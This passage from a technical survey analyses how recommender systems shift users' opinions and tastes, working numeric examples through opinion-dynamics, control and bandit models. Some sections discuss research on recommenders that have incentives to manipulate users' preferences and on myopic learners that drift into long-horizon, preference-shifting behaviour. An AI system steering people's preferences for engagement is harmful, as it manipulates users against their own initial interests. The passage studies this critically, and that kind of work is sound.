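That conclusion depends on what rejection does. When the response is close to zero, the rule multiplies the user's opinion by a, which moves it towards 0. A user at −0.8 who sees only content at 0.9 ends at 0.05, which is a large drift for someone who rejects what they see. If rejected content left the opinion alone, the rule for one user would be

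x(t+1) = x(t) + (1 − a)e^(−α(u − x(t))²)(u − x(t)).

Its only fixed point is u, so the threshold disappears. With the same α and a, a user who starts at 0 and sees content at 0.9 comes within 0.1 of it after 15 rounds.

Even in the original model, a recommender can lead people to a distant position in stages. Grünter and colleagues prove that everyone converges to 1 if the recommender always chooses the content with the largest response. This policy, which they call greedy, maximises progress towards a target opinion rather than immediate clicks. For a single user who starts at 0, with α = 4 and a = 0.5, the first item is at 0.35, and later ones stay slightly ahead of the user. The opinion passes 0.9 after 18 rounds, whereas content fixed at 1 would have left it at 0.02. The process can stall if the recommender assumes that users tolerate more distant content than they do.

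### One friend accepts, the other doesn't

The thresholds for agreement in this model depend only on α, not on the network or on a, but the network influences which fixed point people reach. For example, two friends might both see content at 0.9, with α = 4 and a = 0.5. Each gives the other 10% of the social weight under weak contact and 50% under strong contact, and keeps the rest for their own opinion.

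| Contact | Final opinions from 0.9 and 0.05 | Final opinions from 0.9 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 and 0.05 | 0.90 and 0.05 |
| Weak | 0.80 and 0.17 | 0.80 and 0.17 |
| Strong | 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.90 and 0.90 |

Strong contact brings the two friends into agreement, but which way they agree depends on where the second friend starts. A second friend who starts at 0.05 pulls the first away from the content. If the second friend starts at 0.4, contact brings them close enough to accept content they would have rejected alone.

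Weak contact leaves a lasting disagreement. Grünter and colleagues conjecture that lasting disagreement is impossible if a is large enough, and that a must be larger in poorly connected networks. For these two friends the threshold is about 0.78, so the example doesn't contradict the conjecture. The condition matters because real networks often consist of groups with few links between them.

### Influence that passes through the platform

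Users can also affect one another without being friends, because a recommender uses one person's responses to choose content for others. Davidson and Ye simulate this with 500 anchored users over 1,000 rounds, repeating each setting 50 times. Their recommender scores an item partly by how much the user has liked and watched it, and partly by its share of all users' recent likes. The parameter ω sets the weight of that share.

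With 11 evenly spaced positions in the catalogue, the outcome changes when ω, the weight on popularity, is about 0.5. Below that, opinions move further from the average and become more extreme, especially if the population starts out mostly moderate. Above it, a single item, usually a neutral one, tends to go viral, and opinions gather around it. If the recommender counts likes over a longer period, ω must be larger before any item goes viral.

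None of this is a theorem. Davidson and Ye leave open the mathematical condition under which content goes viral. One can, however, prove what happens afterwards. In their model everyone watches half of any neutral item, whatever their own opinion. With their main setting for susceptibility, a user who sees only neutral content follows

x(t+1) = 0.45 x(t) + 0.1 x(0),

which is a contraction and settles at 18% of the initial opinion. Someone who starts at 0.8 ends at about 0.15. The fall in polarization that the simulations report (measured as average distance from the mean) therefore comes from large individual drift.

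A platform can also choose which people influence one another. *Coevolution of Opinion Dynamics and Recommendation System* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2024) studies a recommender that connects only users whose opinions are similar enough. Each user then adopts an average of the opinions they see. If similarity is measured by the distance between opinions, opinions stop changing after finitely many rounds. At that point, connected users agree, and the remaining clusters are too far apart to be connected.

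The remaining clusters must be farther apart than the connection distance, which limits how many can fit in the space of opinions. For one topic on a scale from 0 to 1, with a connection distance of 0.2, at most five clusters can remain. Social contact averages opinions within each cluster but can't bring the clusters together, because the platform has removed the links between them.

### When friends hold each other back

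The anchored model with fixed items lets us separate the effect of contact between users from that of the platform's choices. A user starts at 0.1 and always sees an item at 1. Everyone has λ = 0.2 and gives content a weight of 0.25. Two friends give each other a weight of 0.25, and any remaining weight goes to memory.

| The friend | User ends at | Friend ends at | Friend without contact |
|---|---|---|---|
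| No friend | 0.55 | – | – |
| Starts at 0.1, sees the same item | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Starts at 0.1, sees no recommendations | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Starts at −0.1, sees an item at −1 | 0.275 | −0.275 | −0.55 |

Contact with a friend who sees the same content and has the same initial opinion does not reduce a user's drift, because both opinions move together. If the two friends see opposite content, contact reduces each one's drift from 0.45 to 0.175.

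The friend who sees no recommendations limits how far the user moves towards the item, but also moves towards it. *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* (Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this indirect influence with a television channel whose viewers talk to people who don't watch it. The paper also calculates how far a recommender that shows everyone the same item can move each person in the long run. For the third row of the table, items between 0 and 1 can bring the user anywhere from 0.06 to 0.46, and the friend anywhere from 0.08 to 0.28. The paper describes every combination within such bounds as reachable, but a single shared item moves both people up or down together, so the recommender can't bring the user to 0.46 while leaving the friend at 0.08.

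In the third row, contact reduces the viewer's drift but raises the combined drift from 0.45 to 0.54. This follows from a simple balance. When opinions have settled, the pull of each person's initial opinion exactly offsets the pulls of friends and content. If friends influence each other equally, their pulls on one another cancel in the sum over the whole population. With the same λ for everyone, this leaves

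total drift = ((1 − λ)/λ) × Σ b_i (item − final opinion of user i),

where movements in opposite directions count with opposite signs. If all the content lies on one side of the population, friends who hold viewers back keep them further from the content, so the content keeps pulling harder and the total drift grows. Contact then spreads the effect over more people. If different users see content on opposite sides, the terms partly cancel and contact can reduce everyone's drift.

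Friends can also cause drift. Suppose that two people start at 0.1 and 0.9, with the same weights as before. With no recommender, contact brings them to 0.37 and 0.63. If a recommender always shows each of them an item at their own initial opinion, they drift less and end at 0.30 and 0.70, because the content reinforces where they began. If it shows both the average, 0.5, they drift more than they would with no recommender and end at 0.40 and 0.60. Sprenger and colleagues prove that a greedy recommender chooses the average when it has to show everyone the same item, and that opinions then converge.

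## Does optimising only the next click limit the drift?

Most of the drift described so far came from greedy recommenders, whose rule gives no credit for changing anyone's tastes. To compare them with recommenders that plan, let x be the user's preference state, r(x, q) the expected click or rating for item q, and F(x, q) the state after the user has seen q. A greedy recommender shows the item with the largest

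r(x, q).

A far-sighted recommender with n rounds left shows the item with the largest

r(x, q) + Vₙ₋₁(F(x, q)),

where Vₙ₋₁ is the most it can expect to earn in the remaining n − 1 rounds, given the tastes that q leaves behind. If items can't change tastes, this second term is the same for every item and the two recommenders agree.

### Incentive and effect

The second term creates an incentive for the recommender to change the user's tastes. Dropping the term removes that incentive, but F still describes what happens to those tastes.

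Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve a system's performance, and hidden if the system learns as though the incentive were absent. A recommender that predicts clicks has an incentive to make users more predictable, but a myopic learning rule, which counts only the present round, should hide that incentive. They add in a footnote that they often prefer a system with no incentive to change people's preferences to one with an incentive to preserve them, since the second might also resist changes that come from good arguments or evidence.

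Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that recommenders trained for long-term engagement have direct incentives to manipulate users, and that myopic recommenders can still influence users in systematically undesirable ways.

### Two items that differ in persuasiveness

In Dean and Morgenstern's sphere model, every item has the same step size η. If the recommender must also show one item forever, the greedy and far-sighted choices are the same, because the nearest item gets the highest rating in every round. The two choices can differ when items have different step sizes.

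Suppose item A lies 30° from the user and has η = 0.01, while item B lies 45° away on the other side and has η = 1. The rule tan θ(t) = tan θ(0)/(1 + η)^t gives the following ratings and drift.

| Rounds | Total rating, always A | Total rating, always B | Drift, always A | Drift, always B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.2° | 18.4° |
| 4 | 3.48 | 3.56 | 1.0° | 41.4° |
| 10 | 8.75 | 9.56 | 2.4° | 44.9° |
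| 100 | 93.6 | 99.6 | 18° | 45° |
| 500 | 492 | 500 | 29.8° | 45° |

The greedy recommender picks A and keeps showing it, since the lock-in argument holds even when step sizes differ. A recommender that plans for four or more rounds does better with B. Over ten rounds, no mixture of the two items does better than showing B every time.

Greedy recommendation changes the direction of the drift, slows it and reduces its final size by a third. After ten rounds, the user has drifted 2.4°, compared with almost 45° under the non-greedy recommender, but A eventually moves the user the full 30°. The drift is slow only by chance, because the greedy rule doesn't include η. If A also had η = 1, the greedy recommender would move the user 29° in five rounds.

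In other cases, greedy recommendation prevents nearly all the drift. Recall the user who mildly dislikes the only two items in the catalogue, 100° away on either side. With η = 0.1 for both, the greedy recommender keeps this user within about 1° of the start, and the ratings over 100 rounds add up to about −17. A planner could show the left-hand item eight times, which pushes the user far enough right to start liking the other item, and then show the right-hand item for the remaining 92 rounds. The ratings then add up to about 51, and the user has moved 99°. A greedy recommender would never follow this plan, because it doesn't count the later gains that make up for the early bad ratings.

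### How a greedy system can start to plan

Krueger and colleagues show that a myopic learning rule doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour. In one of their tests, a learner chooses each round to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on both its current choice and its previous one.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

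Defecting always raises the score by half a point in the current round and lowers it by one point in the next. A learner that maximises only its current score should therefore defect every time, even though constant defection earns −½ per round and constant cooperation earns 0.

Simple myopic learners almost always defected, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which several learners run in parallel and copies of the best fifth periodically replace the worst fifth. Each learner still optimised only its present reward, but many populations now cooperated, particularly large ones with short intervals between replacements. Learners that happened to cooperate had better scores at each replacement, so they spread.

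Even without this selection, a standard method called Q-learning, set to ignore future rewards and explore 10% of the time, kept cooperating in 80–90% of rounds in three of five runs. Its estimates were distorted because it usually repeated its previous action, so it was mostly comparing the payoff of 0 for repeated cooperation with the −½ for repeated defection.

The two-item example shows how this could happen on a platform. Suppose engineers test two greedy recommenders for ten rounds each and keep the one with the higher total rating. The first has an exact estimate of the user's tastes, so it shows A and gets a total of 8.75. The second's initial estimate is 8° off towards B, so it starts with B. Showing B once makes it the nearest item, and this recommender gets a total of 9.56. The engineers would keep the less accurate recommender, which moves the user 45°, even though neither one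 plans ahead.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing an article in the top position always raised the reader's interest in its topic, so tastes drifted with or without population-based training. Population-based training made predictions accurate sooner and made interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only among recommenders with accuracy above 60%. Among less accurate ones, population-based training reduced drift.

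As a remedy, they tried moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that if it gave up immediate reward for more later, another learner would receive the later reward. This mostly restored defection in the simple tests but did not work well in the news simulation.

### Greedy and far-sighted recommenders in simulation

Carroll and colleagues trained two recommenders on the same simulated users: a greedy one, which optimises only the next click, and a far-sighted one. The simulation represents each user's tastes as a direction on a circle, starting near 130°. Users shift their tastes partly towards what they expect to be shown. In two regions of the circle they choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more clicks from them. The far-sighted recommender drove users' tastes to one spot on the circle, and the greedy one had the same effect but much more weakly.

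The table gives the total value of the items that users chose, measured in three ways.

| Tastes used to value the chosen items | Greedy | Far-sighted |
|---|---|---|
| The user's tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| The user's initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| The tastes the user would have had with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

Judged by users' initial tastes, the items they chose under the far-sighted recommender had slightly negative value. Under the greedy one, the chosen items were worth about a third as much by users' initial tastes as by their later tastes. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setup in which a far-sighted recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate. The comparison shows that both effects can occur together, but their sizes depend on the invented users.

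Jiang and colleagues compared five recommenders on their unbounded user, whose interest in an item rises or falls by δ with each showing, depending on whether they click. The catalogue has 100 items, and the recommender shows five per round for 5,000 rounds. Initial interests are random between −1 and 1, and each item's δ is random between −0.01 and 0.01. The speed of degeneracy is the combined drift over all items (the square root of the sum of squares) divided by the number of rounds. Averaged over 30 runs, the order from fastest to slowest was:

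| Recommender | Which five items it shows |
|---|---|
| Optimal Oracle | Those with the largest δ |
| Oracle | Those that interest the user most at present |
| Thompson sampling | Those with the highest click rates, after drawing a plausible rate for each item at random |
| UCB (upper confidence bound) | Items never shown before, then those with the best click rate plus a bonus for few showings |
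| Random | Any five |

The Oracle is a greedy recommender with perfect knowledge. Thompson sampling and UCB have to learn from clicks, and they treat each item's appeal as fixed. Only the Optimal Oracle uses information about how tastes change.

Under the paper's long-run formula, the Optimal Oracle, which deliberately chooses the most changeable items, causes drift of about 0.021 per round, since the five largest of 100 random values of δ average about 0.0094. The Oracle, which is greedy with perfect knowledge, settles on liked items whose δ is positive but otherwise ordinary, so its drift is about 0.013 per round. Random selection gives about 0.002. Drift is therefore only about 40% slower under the Oracle than under the Optimal Oracle, while random selection slows it by about 90%.

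The Oracle ends up with positive values of δ because items with negative δ, to which the paper's Theorem 2 doesn't apply, drop out of its list. When the Oracle shows a well-liked item with negative δ, interest in that item sinks until another replaces it.

Jiang and colleagues' claim that the Optimal Oracle maximises long-term clicks as well as drift can't be right for items that the user dislikes at the start. If δ is positive and interest begins at −0.5, the user usually doesn't click, so interest falls further, almost certainly without limit. About half the items with the largest δ start below zero, and the Optimal Oracle shows them anyway. In the long run it should get two or three clicks per round, compared with nearly five for the greedy Oracle.

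A truly far-sighted recommender would choose among items that the user already likes. If we ignore chance, an item with initial interest μ₀ > 0 and positive δ, shown every round, misses about

−ln(1 − e^(−μ₀)) / δ

clicks before the user clicks on it practically every time. An item with μ₀ = 0.9 and δ = 0.002 misses about 260 clicks, and one with μ₀ = 0.5 and δ = 0.0095 misses about 98. Greed selects the first item and planning the second, whose δ is almost five times as large. Planning therefore still speeds up the drift in this model, though for a different reason from the paper's.

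### Why a little noise can speed up drift

Jiang and colleagues argue that a greedy recommender with perfect knowledge produces the fastest degeneracy under what they call the surfacing assumption. This assumption is that, after some time, the items in which the user's interest grows without limit occupy the top places in the user's ranking, ordered by how fast that interest grows. The greedy recommender selects the items the user likes most, which are then also the ones in which interest grows fastest.

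The assumption can fail because interest in an item changes only when the recommender shows it. Suppose there is one slot and two items. Interest in the first starts at 1 and grows by 1% per showing, while interest in the second starts at 0.9 and would grow by 10%. The greedy recommender always shows the first item, and after 50 showings interest in it is only 1.64. If random errors make the recommender show the second item twice at the start, interest in that item rises to 1.09, so the recommender keeps showing it, and after 50 showings interest in it is about 106.

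Jiang and colleagues found the same effect in simulations. They added random errors of up to ±ε to the Oracle's knowledge of the user's interests and ran the Oracle for 20,000 rounds, with values of ε up to 10. Degeneracy was faster with a small amount of noise than with perfect knowledge. It slowed as the noise grew, because the selection became increasingly random.

Exploration can therefore speed up or slow down the drift, and so can a larger catalogue. With more items, the two Oracles caused faster degeneracy because the fastest-changing items were more extreme. Thompson sampling and UCB caused slower degeneracy because they spent longer exploring. With 10,000 items and five slots, UCB needs 2,000 rounds to show every item once. This slows the drift only temporarily, since UCB then starts to concentrate on what the user likes.

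### What planning can gain

In these examples planning mostly increases drift, but *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2022) describes a case in which planning would reduce it. The recommender offers a menu of k of the n items, and the user picks one. The probability of each choice is proportional to a score that depends on the user's memory, meaning the share of past choices that went to each item. The platform earns a payment for each choice, and the payments can change over time without warning.

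In the first construction, each menu has two items. The recommender earns a reward when the user chooses item 1 in the first half or item 2 in the second. Each choice of item 1 makes the user like item 1 more and item 2 less. Suppose that each half lasts 10,000 rounds and that the reward is 1 for item 1 and 10 for item 2. With many items and low minimum scores, a greedy recommender gets the user to choose item 1 about 99% of the time in the first half. In the second half, the user chooses item 2 only about 23% of the time, even if it is on every menu, and the total reward is about 33,000. A recommender that knew the rewards in advance would keep item 1 off the menu throughout the first half to preserve the user's taste for item 2. The user would then choose item 2 50% of the time in the second half, for a total reward of 50,000.

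Planning helps only if the recommender can predict the rewards. If item 2 never yields any, holding back gives up the whole 10,000. A second construction supports the opposite conclusion. The user will choose item c in later rounds only if they chose it often in the early rounds, when it yields no reward, so a planner has to build up the user's taste for it in advance.

Agarwal and Brown derive their Theorem 1 from these constructions. It concerns regret, here the shortfall against the best option in some benchmark set. No algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds T if the benchmark is the best fixed way of choosing menus. The same is true if the benchmark is the best mix of choices available to a user whose past choices are spread evenly over all items. Both results hold even if the recommender knows exactly how the user's preferences respond.

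Early choices are hard to undo when all past choices count equally. If a user has picked an item in 500 of the first 1,000 rounds, it takes 4,000 more rounds without that item to bring its share down to 10%. Exploring several distant memory states in turn can therefore take exponentially long.

Agarwal and Brown then give an algorithm whose regret grows at most like T^(3/4), ignoring logarithms. They measure regret against the best mix of choices that the recommender can produce whatever the user's history. The algorithm first learns how preferences respond by keeping the user's choices close to evenly spread, and then optimises. The guarantee requires that every item keeps a minimum score and that behaviour near an even spread reveals behaviour everywhere else.

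This benchmark can be low. Suppose the menu shows five of 100 items, and some history would reduce the best-paying item's score to 0.05 while the others score 1. After that history, the user picks the item at most 0.05/4.05 = 1.2% of the time, even if it is always on the menu. The benchmark then excludes every mix that gives the item a larger share. Agarwal and Brown see this as an argument for diversity, because a recommender that avoids concentrated consumption also avoids states from which it is hard to bring the user back.

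In the sequel, *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (2023), Agarwal and Brown give older choices less weight. If each round reduces the weight of earlier choices by 1%, an item's share falls from 50% to 10% after about 160 rounds in which the user doesn't choose it, however long the user has been on the platform. The recommender can therefore move the user's preferences and later move them back.

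This allows a much stronger guarantee if an item's score stays within a constant factor σ of (1 − λ) × its share in memory + λ, where λ is a small constant that keeps the user slightly open to every item. Such users come to like whatever they have recently chosen. If the length of memory grows with T, but more slowly than T, the algorithm's regret per round tends to zero against almost every mix of choices. The benchmark excludes only mixes that come within 4kλσ² of ignoring some items. For menus of k = 5 out of 100 items, with λ = 0.001 and σ = 1, this margin is 2%, so the benchmark includes a user who picks the item with the highest reward 98% of the time.

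The platform makes this gain by changing the user's tastes. With an even memory, the user would pick that item from a menu of five only 20% of the time. Each time the user picks it, its score rises, and the algorithm keeps steering the user towards it until the user almost always wants it. When another item starts to yield a higher reward, the algorithm moves the user again. Low regret in this theorem is therefore compatible with repeated and almost unlimited drift.

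Planning becomes computationally hard without the assumption that liking follows recent choices. A mix of choices can last only if the memory it creates still lets the recommender produce that mix, which makes it a fixed point of the loop. Agarwal and Brown prove that, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false, no efficient algorithm can approximate the value of the best such fixed point even to within a factor proportional to 1/n. This holds even if the preference model is known and payments never change. If memory is also short, then for some smooth preference models no algorithm can compete with even the modest benchmark over any number of rounds up to about n^(log n).

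## Can recommendations be designed to leave preferences unchanged?

Even a greedy recommender changes users' tastes, so a designer who wants to keep them unchanged has to make that an explicit goal. Dean and Morgenstern score each round by p(t)·p(0), the cosine of the angle between the user's current and initial tastes. Regret is then the total shortfall from the maximum score of 1, so a user whose tastes are 30° from where they started adds 0.13 to it every round.

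An item exactly at p(0) would score the maximum on both this measure and ratings, but few catalogues contain one. Always showing the closest item instead doesn't solve the problem. By Proposition 5, if the recommender shows the same item forever, regret grows in proportion to time, because the user's preference moves to that item and stays there. With an item 30° from p(0), a thousand rounds add about 134 to the regret.

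Dean and Morgenstern state the proposition for every item other than p(0) itself, but it fails for the exact opposite of p(0) and for any item at right angles to p(0), because neither moves the user. The right-angle case means that a recommender could get a perfect score on the objective by showing people only items that leave them completely indifferent, so the score has to be read together with the ratings.

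### Drawing items at random

Dean and Morgenstern's remedy is to draw each round's item independently from fixed probabilities α₁, α₂, and so on. The average effect on the user then depends on one matrix,

Σ = α₁ q₁q₁ᵀ + α₂ q₂q₂ᵀ + ...

Each round turns p into (I + ηΣ)p on average, before the vector is rescaled to length 1. The matrix Σ stretches each of its eigenvectors by a factor λ, the eigenvalue, without turning it, so each round multiplies the part of the user's tastes along that eigenvector by 1 + ηλ on average. The part with the largest eigenvalue, λ₁, outgrows the rest, and the user ends up at the leading eigenvector v₁ or at −v₁. To keep the user's tastes where they started, the recommender chooses probabilities that make v₁ equal to p(0).

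Suppose tastes have two coordinates, the user starts at (1, 0), and the catalogue has two items, one 30° to each side of the user. If the recommender shows each with probability ½, the off-diagonal terms of Σ cancel, leaving diagonal entries of 0.75 and 0.25. The leading eigenvector of Σ is then (1, 0), the user's initial preference.

This balance is stable because an item's pull is strongest when it is about 45° from the user's tastes. If those tastes shift towards the right-hand item, that item's pull weakens and the left-hand item's pull grows. With items 60° to either side, the nearer item instead pulls harder, the entries of Σ become 0.25 and 0.75, and the user's tastes move to a direction at right angles to where they began.

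One example is the earlier user whose step sizes shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. With the two items at 30°, a linear approximation puts this user typically about 5° from the midpoint after 100 rounds and 2° after 1,000. If the recommender showed only one of the items, the user would drift almost the full 30° within 100 rounds.

Randomization changes preferences less but lowers ratings. A repeated item ends with a rating of 1 and an alignment with initial tastes of 0.87, while randomization gives an average rating close to 0.87 and an alignment close to 1.

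### Why a constant step size never settles

If the user's sensitivity doesn't fade, each item keeps moving them by the same amount. With η = 0.1, showing an item once moves the user in the example 2.3° from the midpoint, and showing it several times in a row moves them further. In the long run, the user is typically about 7° from the midpoint, or 2.5° if η is 0.01. Both items always attract this user, so the user stays within the 60° wedge between the items but never converges. Dean and Morgenstern remark that, for small constant steps, one can still show that the user probably comes close to v₁ at some point.

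The same distinction appears in statistics, where Dean and Morgenstern found their method. Oja's algorithm uses the same update rule, with data points in place of items, to estimate the main direction of variation in a stream of data. *Streaming PCA* (Pham, Rinaldo and Sarkar, 2026) gives the standard requirements for the algorithm to converge. The step sizes must add up to infinity, so that the estimate can reach the right direction. Their squares must have a finite sum, so that the estimate stops moving, and constant steps violate this second requirement.

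A recommender can't replace a poor step size with a better one, as a statistician can, because the step size is a property of the user. It also can't use Pham and colleagues' remedy of averaging many mediocre estimates into one good one, because nobody can replace a person's present taste with the average of their past tastes.

A recommender can, however, avoid long runs of the same item by strictly alternating the two. A user with η = 0.1 then swings between about 1.2° left and 1.2° right, a much smaller range than under coin tosses, even though the recommender shows each item just as often. Independent draws make the theorem easier to prove, but they also cause most of the fluctuation.

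### When do suitable probabilities exist?

Proposition 8 turns the question into a search for non-negative weights x, one per item. Write Q for the matrix whose columns are the items and v for the target. The weights must satisfy

Q diag(Qᵀv) x = v and I − Q diag(x) Qᵀ ⪰ 0,

and dividing them by their sum gives the probabilities. The first condition makes v an eigenvector. The second means that no other direction has a larger eigenvalue. It still permits a tie, as when the two items in the example are 45° to either side, and then nothing brings the user back to v.

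Proposition 9 gives this condition in geometric terms. The target must be a sum of items with positive weights, after reversing the sign of any item that a user at the target would dislike. No item's weight may be too large relative to the item's affinity with the target.

In the plane, the condition reduces to a rule about two angles. If the user is between two items, at angle a from the first and b from the second, the probabilities of showing the first and second items must be in the ratio sin 2b to sin 2a. The user's preferences then stay unchanged if a + b is less than 90°. For items at 20° and 40°, the nearer one is shown 61% of the time.

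Preferences are easier to leave unchanged when tastes have more dimensions. Suppose tastes have 20 coordinates and 20 items surround the user evenly, each 60° away. Showing any one of them forever would move the user's tastes 60°. Drawing from all 20 with equal probability gives eigenvalues of 0.25 along the user's tastes and 0.04 in every other direction, so the user's tastes stay where they are, although the average rating is only 0.5. The catalogue needs items on all sides of each user, but not an item near every user, which would take millions of items in 20 dimensions.

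A user at the edge of the catalogue has no such ring of items, but the recommender can sometimes still hold them in place by showing content they dislike. Suppose one item is 10° to the user's right and another is 105° to the right. The first pulls them right and the second pushes them left, and the balance is stable if the disliked item gets 41% of the showings. The average rating is then 0.48. Repeating the liked item would bring the rating close to 1 and move the user only 10°, so preventing this small drift roughly halves the average rating.

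When several sets of probabilities would work, Dean and Morgenstern choose the one with the largest gap λ₁ − λ₂, because a larger gap brings the user back faster. The sum of the two largest eigenvalues is a convex function of the matrix, so standard software can find the best probabilities. The objective as printed is a ratio and is only quasi-concave, not concave as the paper states, but using the probabilities themselves as the unknowns makes the problem convex. Avoiding disliked content adds a condition that isn't convex, so they suggest restricting the draw to items close to the target.

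### What does the guarantee promise?

Corollary 6 is the formal result. It assumes that the user's step size in round t is η/(t + s), where the offset s sets how insensitive the user already is at the start. The user must begin within 45° of v₁, and the parameters must satisfy

η ≥ 8/(λ₁ − λ₂) and s ≥ 1 + 2C²η²M² log(2CMTη/δ).

Here M measures the spread of the items, and C is a constant below 175. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every round t up to T satisfies

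1 − (p(t)·v₁)² ≤ 4e² (s + 2)/(s + 1 + t).

The left side is at most 1 and 4e² is about 29.6, so the bound holds trivially until t is roughly 29 times s.

For the two items at 30°, the gap is 0.5 and M is 0.75, so η must be at least 16. With C = 175 and a 5% risk of failure, s is about 300 million, and the bound first drops below 1 after about 8.6 billion items. At one item per second, that takes around 270 years. A better catalogue wouldn't make the bound useful in practice, because the product ηM is at least 8 whatever the items are, which keeps s above about 30 million.

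The constant also has little slack. Dean and Morgenstern take it from *Streaming k-PCA* by Huang, Niles-Weed and Ward (2021), where the formula gives about 172.

A user who meets these conditions needs little protection from preference change. With η = 16 and s = 300 million, a million showings of an item 30° away would move them only 1.3° towards it. Dean and Morgenstern suggest that a recommender could reach the required offset by repeating a single item at first, while the user's sensitivity falls. But if this user started at s = 1, the first showing would bring them within 2° of the item, and the later randomization would have to undo that drift when their preferences could barely be moved.

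Corollary 7 converts the bound into a bound on regret. If v₁ equals p(0) and the user and all the items in the draw have non-negative affinities with one another, regret grows only like log T. With the same constants, however, it takes more than 600 billion rounds for this regret bound to fall below the regret from repeating one item.

Dean and Morgenstern note that the conditions can be relaxed somewhat if the formula is made more complicated, and that a smaller η slows convergence. The fading user from the example supports this, since that user has η = 1, far below 16, and still gets within about 2° of the midpoint after 1,000 rounds. The method seems to work much better than the corollary shows, but nobody has stated a guarantee with constants that make it useful within a human lifetime.

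### Finding out where the user started

All of this requires knowing p(0). The recommender can estimate it only from ratings, and showing an item to get a rating changes the user's preferences. Suppose the user with η = 0.1 rates the right-hand item and then the left-hand one. The ratings are 0.866 and 0.845, although the user's initial affinity for both items was the same. A recommender that treated both ratings as measurements of p(0) would place the user 1.2° too far to the right.

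Proposition 10 shows that if the items shown so far span every dimension and the ratings contain no noise, any small change in the starting preferences p(0) would change some rating, so the ratings retain the information about p(0). This is local invertibility, which doesn't by itself rule out two very different starting points producing identical ratings.

If the step sizes are known, the recommender can use the ratings to solve for the user's initial vector, p(0). After a rating y, the user's vector has length √(1 + (2η + η²)y²) before it is rescaled to length 1. The recommender can compute this length, so it can undo each update in turn, and every rating becomes a linear equation for p(0). Once the items span every dimension, the equations have exactly one solution. In the example, undoing the first update turns the second rating of 0.845 back into the initial affinity of 0.866.

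Noise is the main obstacle, because undoing the updates magnifies errors in the ratings. Later ratings depend less and less on where the user began. With η = 0.1 and ratings around 0.87, an error of 0.05 in a rating after 50 rounds becomes an error of nearly 2 in the estimated initial affinity, and affinities only range from −1 to 1. Early ratings are therefore far more informative than late ones, but a system with 20 dimensions needs at least 20 ratings. Dean and Morgenstern leave estimation from noisy ratings to future work. Their method also requires knowing the user's step size, which no platform observes directly.

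Randomization pulls the user towards a fixed target, the estimate of their initial preferences p(0). If the estimate is good, this should eventually reverse the drift that the measurements caused, but if it is off by 8°, the user will end up 8° away from p(0).

### Control designs: stable is not the same as stationary

Control engineers usually choose an objective function and derive the recommender that optimizes it. *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* does this for many connected users with anchored opinions. Its objective rewards engagement, defined as the user's opinion times the recommendation. It penalizes extreme opinions, strong recommendations, differences between neighbours' recommendations, and deviation from the opinions users would settle on without the recommender.

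For one user and one topic, the cost at each moment is

−w_E x u + w_P x² + w_D (x − x_eq)² + w_X u²,

where x is the opinion, u the recommendation and x_eq the opinion without a recommender. The paper's Lemma 3 then requires

w_P + w_D > w_E²/(4w_X).

For a given opinion x, the recommendation u = w_E x/(2w_X) minimizes the objective, which then equals (w_P + w_D − w_E²/(4w_X)) x² plus smaller terms. If the coefficient of x² is negative, more extreme opinions lower the objective without limit. If the condition holds, the optimal recommender stabilizes the system, and opinions converge to a single equilibrium.

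That equilibrium can be far from where the user would otherwise be. Suppose a user with x_eq = 0.3 is pulled equally by their own beliefs and by the recommendation, and every weight except w_E is 1. The condition then allows any w_E below 2.83.

| Engagement weight w_E | Recommendation settles at | Opinion settles at | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 2.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
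| 2.5 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| 2.8 | 2.10 | 1.20 | 2.52 |

All four systems are stable, but only the second leaves the user at 0.3. A higher engagement weight makes the user more extreme, while a lower one makes the user more moderate because the penalties on extreme opinions and strong recommendations both pull towards zero. Keeping the user at 0.3 gives up more than three quarters of the engagement available at a weight of 2.5.

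The paper also gives examples of other failures at or above the limit. In two examples above it, both with one user and two topics, the best recommender exists but opinions grow without bound, or no recommender achieves the lowest possible cost. In a third example, exactly at the limit, opinions grow but the cost does not reflect this growth.

The design also needs far more information than a platform has. It requires data on every opinion, the social network, how topics influence each other, and how strongly each user holds on to their beliefs. The recommender in *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization* (Chandrasekaran, De Pasquale and colleagues, 2024) uses only clicks. It balances engagement against polarization, with guarantees of optimality and stability. In simulations with anchored users, it reduced polarization significantly while keeping engagement high.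 But low polarization doesn't mean that preferences stayed the same, since moving everyone to the centre would also achieve it.

The choice of objective matters more than the mathematical tools. Sprenger and colleagues maximize engagement using model predictive control, which repeatedly plans several steps ahead with a model of users' opinions. *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) adds a penalty for departing from users' current opinions. If those opinions have already drifted, the penalty helps preserve the drift.

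Users who limit their own drift by gradually giving up clicking lose the benefit of the content. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, whether this is worthwhile depends on how much they value the content compared with keeping their preferences unchanged.

### Should tastes stay where they started?

Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, describe a recommender that is useful because it changes tastes. In each round, the user either picks a recommended item or looks for something on their own, possibly outside the platform. The recommender never shows harmful content, but users can find it themselves. Their tastes move towards whatever they choose, but are also constantly pulled back towards an inherent profile.

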